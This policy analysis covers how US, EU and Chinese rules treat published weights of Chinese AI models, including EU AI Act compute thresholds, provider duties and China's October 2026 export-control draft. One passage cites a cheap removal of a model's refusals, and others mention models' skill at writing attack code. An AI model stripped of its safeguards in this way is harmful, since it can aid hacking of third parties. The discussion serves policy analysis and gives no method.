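The most obvious objection is cost. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), published in August by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese industry experts who said the inquiry was political and would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The experts have an interest in the matter, but the chairmen partly agree with them, conceding that American developers offer nothing to match the Chinese combination of price, performance and flexibility. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supports the report and told Smalley that companies will always neglect security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

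By December, cost was a weaker reason for companies that buy access to a hosted model to choose a Chinese one, because GPT-6.2 Sol had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's price. Switching away from a Chinese model would cost more for a company like Airbnb, which adapts a small model and runs it on its own rented servers.

Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on open models, warning that these could let a few closed companies monopolise the market. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says open models improve security and spread innovation. All three companies have commercial reasons for taking this position. Their argument is for open weights in general, so it supports the chairmen's proposal for an American alternative at least as well as it supports the use of Chinese models. But if a bar on Chinese models takes effect before good American open-weight models exist, the customers it affects will have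 to turn to closed ones.

Researchers have a stronger case for an exception. The most capable models whose internals they can examine are Chinese, and a university with federal contracts might lose access to them if the bar is worded broadly. The government's own testers would have the same problem, because CAISI had to download and run GLM-5.2 to find out what it could do. The chairmen's call for systematic testing makes sense only if their waivers cover this work, as the research exception in the 2025 bill apparently would.

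### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027, when Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships and unpassed bills will lapse. A ban on federal use could still pass, since Krishnamoorthi co-sponsored the earlier bill and a ban would cost most agencies little. The open-weight initiative needs funding, so its prospects are harder to judge.

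The White House's secret framework may come under pressure first. In August five Democratic senators asked the White House how it evaluates models and on what basis it had restricted Anthropic's exports. They also called for public rules set by law. Until January they can only request this information. A committee majority can issue subpoenas, which might obtain the seven pages that Protect Democracy's lawsuit has not. But President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

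## European and Chinese rules on published weights

A Chinese developer does not need Europe's permission to publish a model's weights, although EU law may require it to test the model first. The Chinese government has more power than any other authority over Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek before they upload a model. Since 16 October 2026, it has required companies in China to register certain AI technologies before exporting them, and it treats open publication as a form of export. But it has so far chosen to use little of this power, since it plans to approve open releases almost automatically.

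### What the EU lets open developers skip

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, even from abroad or for free. The Act's preamble lists direct download as one way of doing so. The Act therefore applies to Moonshot if it uploads weights from Beijing and Europeans can download them.

The European Commission published guidelines on these rules in July 2025. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video. The Chinese flagships of 2026 easily exceed that threshold. The Commission's *General FAQ* states that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not law and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the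 Act means.

The developer of a general-purpose model must normally keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Open-weight developers don't have to keep the documentation, give other companies the information or appoint a representative, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

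The law firm Freshfields calls the conditions for this exemption stringent. The developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, offer the model free of charge, and license it so that people are free to use, change and share it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence is too restrictive if some commercial users need a separate agreement.

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro probably fails on that last point because it requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 probably fails too, because it requires the biggest cloud companies to pass a safety review. GLM-5.3-Flash should qualify because it has an ordinary MIT licence. This is awkward because Z.ai would have less paperwork in Europe if it dropped the one licence condition that concerns safety.

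### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also decide to put a model in this class, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't belong there.

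In addition to the ordinary duties, a developer in this class must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, although that protection matters little once the weights are public.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, which is 58% of the threshold. Epoch AI's May table predates Kimi K3, but a standard approximation gives a rough figure:

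training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Each weight takes about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it.

Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion weights per token, so Epoch AI's estimate implies that it was trained on about 30 trillion tokens. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so training it on the same number of tokens would have taken about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice the threshold. K3 would cross the threshold at 16 trillion tokens, about half of what K2.5 appears to have used. K3 is therefore very likely above the threshold, and K3.1 Pro must be further above it, because the Commission counts later training by the same developer towards the model's total.

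It is less clear whether GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that caused the most alarm about hacking in 2026, crosses the threshold. Z.ai's GLM-5, a model of about the same size, uses roughly 40 billion weights per token. If GLM-5.3 does too, it would cross the threshold only if it was trained on at least about 42 trillion tokens, so it may well be below it.

Training compute is a poor guide to the relative ability of models released years apart. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, which would put it above the Act's threshold. Kimi K2.5 took about a quarter as many and scores 22 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index, yet the Act does not presume that it poses systemic risk. The advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, whereas they can measure its hacking ability only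 once it exists.

The Commission's power to classify a model by its own decision is meant to cover such cases. With GLM-5.3, the Commission would have had only the two weeks between the model's announcement and the release of its weights to notice the model, obtain evidence and decide. After that, it could still impose duties on Z.ai, but it couldn't get the weights back.

### Who answers for a foreign or retrained model

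A European company that builds a product on a Chinese model does not automatically become the model's "provider", the Act's term for whoever must meet its obligations for the model. Freshfields gives the case of a developer that supplies its model to another company outside the EU, which then sells a product containing it in Europe. The developer generally counts as the provider, but if it has clearly excluded use in the EU, the company that brings the product to Europe becomes the provider instead.

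Under that rule, a Chinese developer could easily avoid the duties by adding a sentence to its licence that excludes Europe. A company that ignored the exclusion and sold a product there would take on the duties for a model it did not train. It could hardly write a full account of the training data, because it would have only the weights.

Retraining a model can also turn a company into a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* limits this to significant modifications. The test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. For Kimi K2.5, that threshold is about 1.9 × 10^24 operations. If the original model's computing power is unknown and the model is in the systemic-risk class, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

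An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so at a rental price of $2 an hour, reaching the limit for Kimi K2.5 would cost about $2.7 million. Most companies that adapt a model will spend far less. A company like Anysphere, which trained its Composer 2 on a Moonshot base, could exceed the limit and would then have to document its own changes, but not Moonshot's work.

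This is sensible for ordinary fine-tuning, since a hospital that adapts a model to its own records shouldn't have to act like an AI developer. But the House chairmen's report put the cost of removing most refusals from a Z.ai model at $4,400, around 600 times less than the limit for Kimi K2.5. Someone could publish the altered model without becoming a provider under the guidelines, although other laws might apply.

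### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all came out in 2026, so they don't get this extra time.

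In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, to postpone many of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. The proposal did not postpone enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers matter to a company that wants European customers, but much less to one that has no office or assets in the EU and is content to let Europeans download its weights for free.

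Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes as voluntary. Signatories that develop systemic-risk models agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before releasing the model. That is the right time for the report, but the developer can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report.

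### Chinese rules for services

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The rules do not cover organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public.

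Uploading weights to a foreign website therefore probably does not trigger the Chinese rules. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek still have to comply for the chatbots they run in China, as does any company that downloads Kimi K3 and opens its own chatbot there. But the rules mostly cover what a service tells its users, rather than whether a foreign criminal could use a downloaded model to break into a bank. Just Security finds that Chinese law has been adapting to AI particularly in areas such as content generation.

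### Support for open models, and second thoughts

The Chinese government has good reasons to like open weights, which spread Chinese technology to countries that can't afford American models and make China look generous. In July 2026 the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai issued a statement calling open source a vital route to inclusive AI, according to *China Focus* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency. Xinhua contrasted this with the closed American approach, which it called an oligopoly.

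The enthusiasm was still evident on 27 November, when People's Daily published *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). The article opens with the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights and cites a government figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. It covers factories, costs and Southeast Asian languages, but does not mention misuse.

In June the Ministry of Commerce had privately consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Knobloch's *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models* relays a Reuters report based on three people familiar with the talks, two of whom said the restrictions would cover both open and closed models. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* reports that the talks included some unreleased models.

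OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* gives more detail, citing two people involved. The ministry discussed limiting foreign downloads of weights while still letting foreigners use the models as a service. A ban on foreign downloads alone would be almost impossible to enforce, because if anyone in China could download a model freely, someone would soon post a copy abroad. A working ban would therefore mean not publishing the weights at all.

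Two worries seem to have driven the talks. One was losing an asset, since the ministry also asked how to stop Western companies from buying promising Chinese start-ups. The other was cyberattacks. Quartz reports that officials feared someone could turn Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese systems. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank critical of Beijing, makes the same connection, noting that the plan mirrored the American controls on Anthropic's models in June.

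Some Chinese legal scholars had already outlined a stricter system at a meeting in May, according to Quartz, and their conclusions appeared in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. They proposed simple registration for routine open-source software, security vetting for more sensitive tools, and a top tier of frontier systems that developers would keep inside China or not release to the public. The top tier resembles DeepSeek's December policy, except that the state would enforce it.

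In July, therefore, a ban on publishing the strongest Chinese models was a real possibility. *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought a change in regulation might be imminent. The change that came three months later was much milder than a ban.

### The October export draft

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of export controls. The catalogue has one list of technologies that companies may not export under any circumstances and another of technologies whose export is restricted (MOFCOM and MOST, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, English edition, 2025).

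A large model would go on the restricted list if it used more than 10^26 training operations, had more than 2 trillion weights, or ranked among the world's top ten in capability. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, takes these three limits from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" would be restricted at any size, and models trained on "core data" could not leave the country.

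| Model | Weights | Training operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above China's 2 trillion weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 5.8 × 10^24 | no | no |
| GLM-5.3 | 750 billion | unknown | perhaps not | no |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | about 1.9 × 10^25 | very likely | yes |

None of the three models is likely to reach China's limit on operations, which is ten times the EU's. GLM-5.3 could still fall under the top-ten limit, depending on whose ranking the ministries use. That limit would also move as rivals improve, like the tiers in DeepSeek's policy.

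Exporting a restricted model from China requires a licence. In answers published the same day, the Ministry of Commerce said that offering the model through an API or an app would not count as exporting it, but installing it on machines abroad or publishing it openly would. Open releases would get an automatic licence, which the ministry described as more or less immediate on application. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers would not be covered.

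From a safety point of view, this order is strange. Under the draft, a developer that installs a restricted model on one foreign bank's servers could face a full licence review, even if the bank has promised not to pass the model on. If the developer publishes the same weights on Hugging Face, it gets the licence automatically. The bank can then download them without anyone applying for a licence.

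The order makes more sense if the ministry's main aim is to promote Chinese open models while monitoring private deals. Its stated aims include encouraging open source and preventing misuse.

The draft is tougher on hacking. It would put AI that generates and mutates malicious code on the prohibited list and restrict AI that helps find software flaws. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) discusses these proposals alongside GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for seven weeks.

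The ban's effect depends on whether it covers general models such as GLM-5.3, which writes attack code well although Z.ai didn't build it for that purpose. If the ban covers any model that can do this, Chinese developers could no longer publish their best programming models. A ban on only purpose-built hacking tools would miss the models that worry people most. The ministry wrote that the great majority of AI technology could still leave China freely, which suggests that the ban covers only purpose-built tools.

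### Registration in practice

Since 16 October, the ministries have required companies to register before exporting any technology on the proposed list. The requirement also covers exports that had already begun, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Each company judges for itself whether its technology is on the list. The public could comment on the draft catalogue until 15 November.

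Registration is evidently quick. 钛媒体's *MINIMAX：完成近期已发布及预期将发布模型的商务部技术出口登记手续* reports that on 23 October MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of several models, including some that weren't out yet. The evening before, the CCTV-linked account had named DeepSeek and MiniMax as the first leading companies to finish the process. Neither can have needed more than a week, which is too little time to seriously examine what a model can do.

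Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the requirement began. The model has about 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026), well above the draft's limit. The positive article in People's Daily three weeks later suggests that the government had no objection to the release.

Registration still has some use, because the ministry learns which models are coming before the weights are public, and officials could then ask a company to wait. The ministry also says it will keep adjusting the catalogue, so it could later attach conditions to the automatic licence without inventing a new procedure.

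### Standards and voluntary frameworks

China may adopt broader rules. On 3 November its economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The standards could require developers to run tests before publishing weights, or they could cover only data, labelling and the operation of services, where Chinese regulators have more experience.

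The technical groundwork for such tests exists. China's leading AI standards body published its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) says it responds to developments including the worldwide spread of open-source models. The framework describes how Chinese experts understand the risks, but it is not a licensing rule.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in 2025, comes closer to a decision procedure. It sets two kinds of limit for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. If a model crosses a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control deployment, and if it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend deployment or even development.

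A developer that follows the framework has to check an open-weight model for red lines before uploading the weights, because it can't suspend the model afterwards. DeepSeek's policy uses these red lines, but no law requires companies to adopt them.

### Proposals for common rules

A rule in one country can lead developers, or at least their customers, to move to another. An international agreement could reduce that problem, but existing proposals contain little about weights.

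When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024, they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement covered military use of AI and did not limit which models companies could publish. In its answers of October 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry called for dialogue and cooperation with other countries on the spread of AI technology and on loss of control, provided that the two sides treat each other as equals. It did not propose which models developers should keep private.

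By contrast, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to set up in Shanghai in July, is designed to help poorer countries keep up with AI, not to slow the release of dangerous models. The ministry has promised easier exports between members for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. This could give a hospital in a member country a better model than it could otherwise afford.

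On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. None of these is specifically about published weights, but independent checks could matter a great deal if governments agreed to require them before release. Because the G20 includes both the United States and China, it is a more useful forum for this than a group of American allies, but agreement is also harder to reach there.

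### Who could act before an upload

If Moonshot plans to train its next major model, Kimi K4, with more than 10^25 operations, the EU's AI Act requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will pass that threshold. This notice could come months before release, much earlier than any other warning the existing rules provide. The Commission could then ask what tests Moonshot intends to run and threaten a fine if it runs none, but developers do not need the Commission's permission to publish.

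Beijing could refuse. Moonshot might ignore a letter from EU regulators, but it can't ignore China's Ministry of Commerce, because its offices and staff are in China. The ministry would need little new law to make the automatic licence depend on an outside test of what the model can do once its refusals are removed, and to require a full review if the result is bad.

Even people who worry about published weights have reason to be wary of that power. A ministry that can withhold a model for safety can also withhold it to keep the best hacking tools for the Chinese state, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it had done. The talks in June mixed national advantage with cyber risk from the start. Publishing a test and the reason for each refusal would make the system easier to trust, but the draft requires neither.
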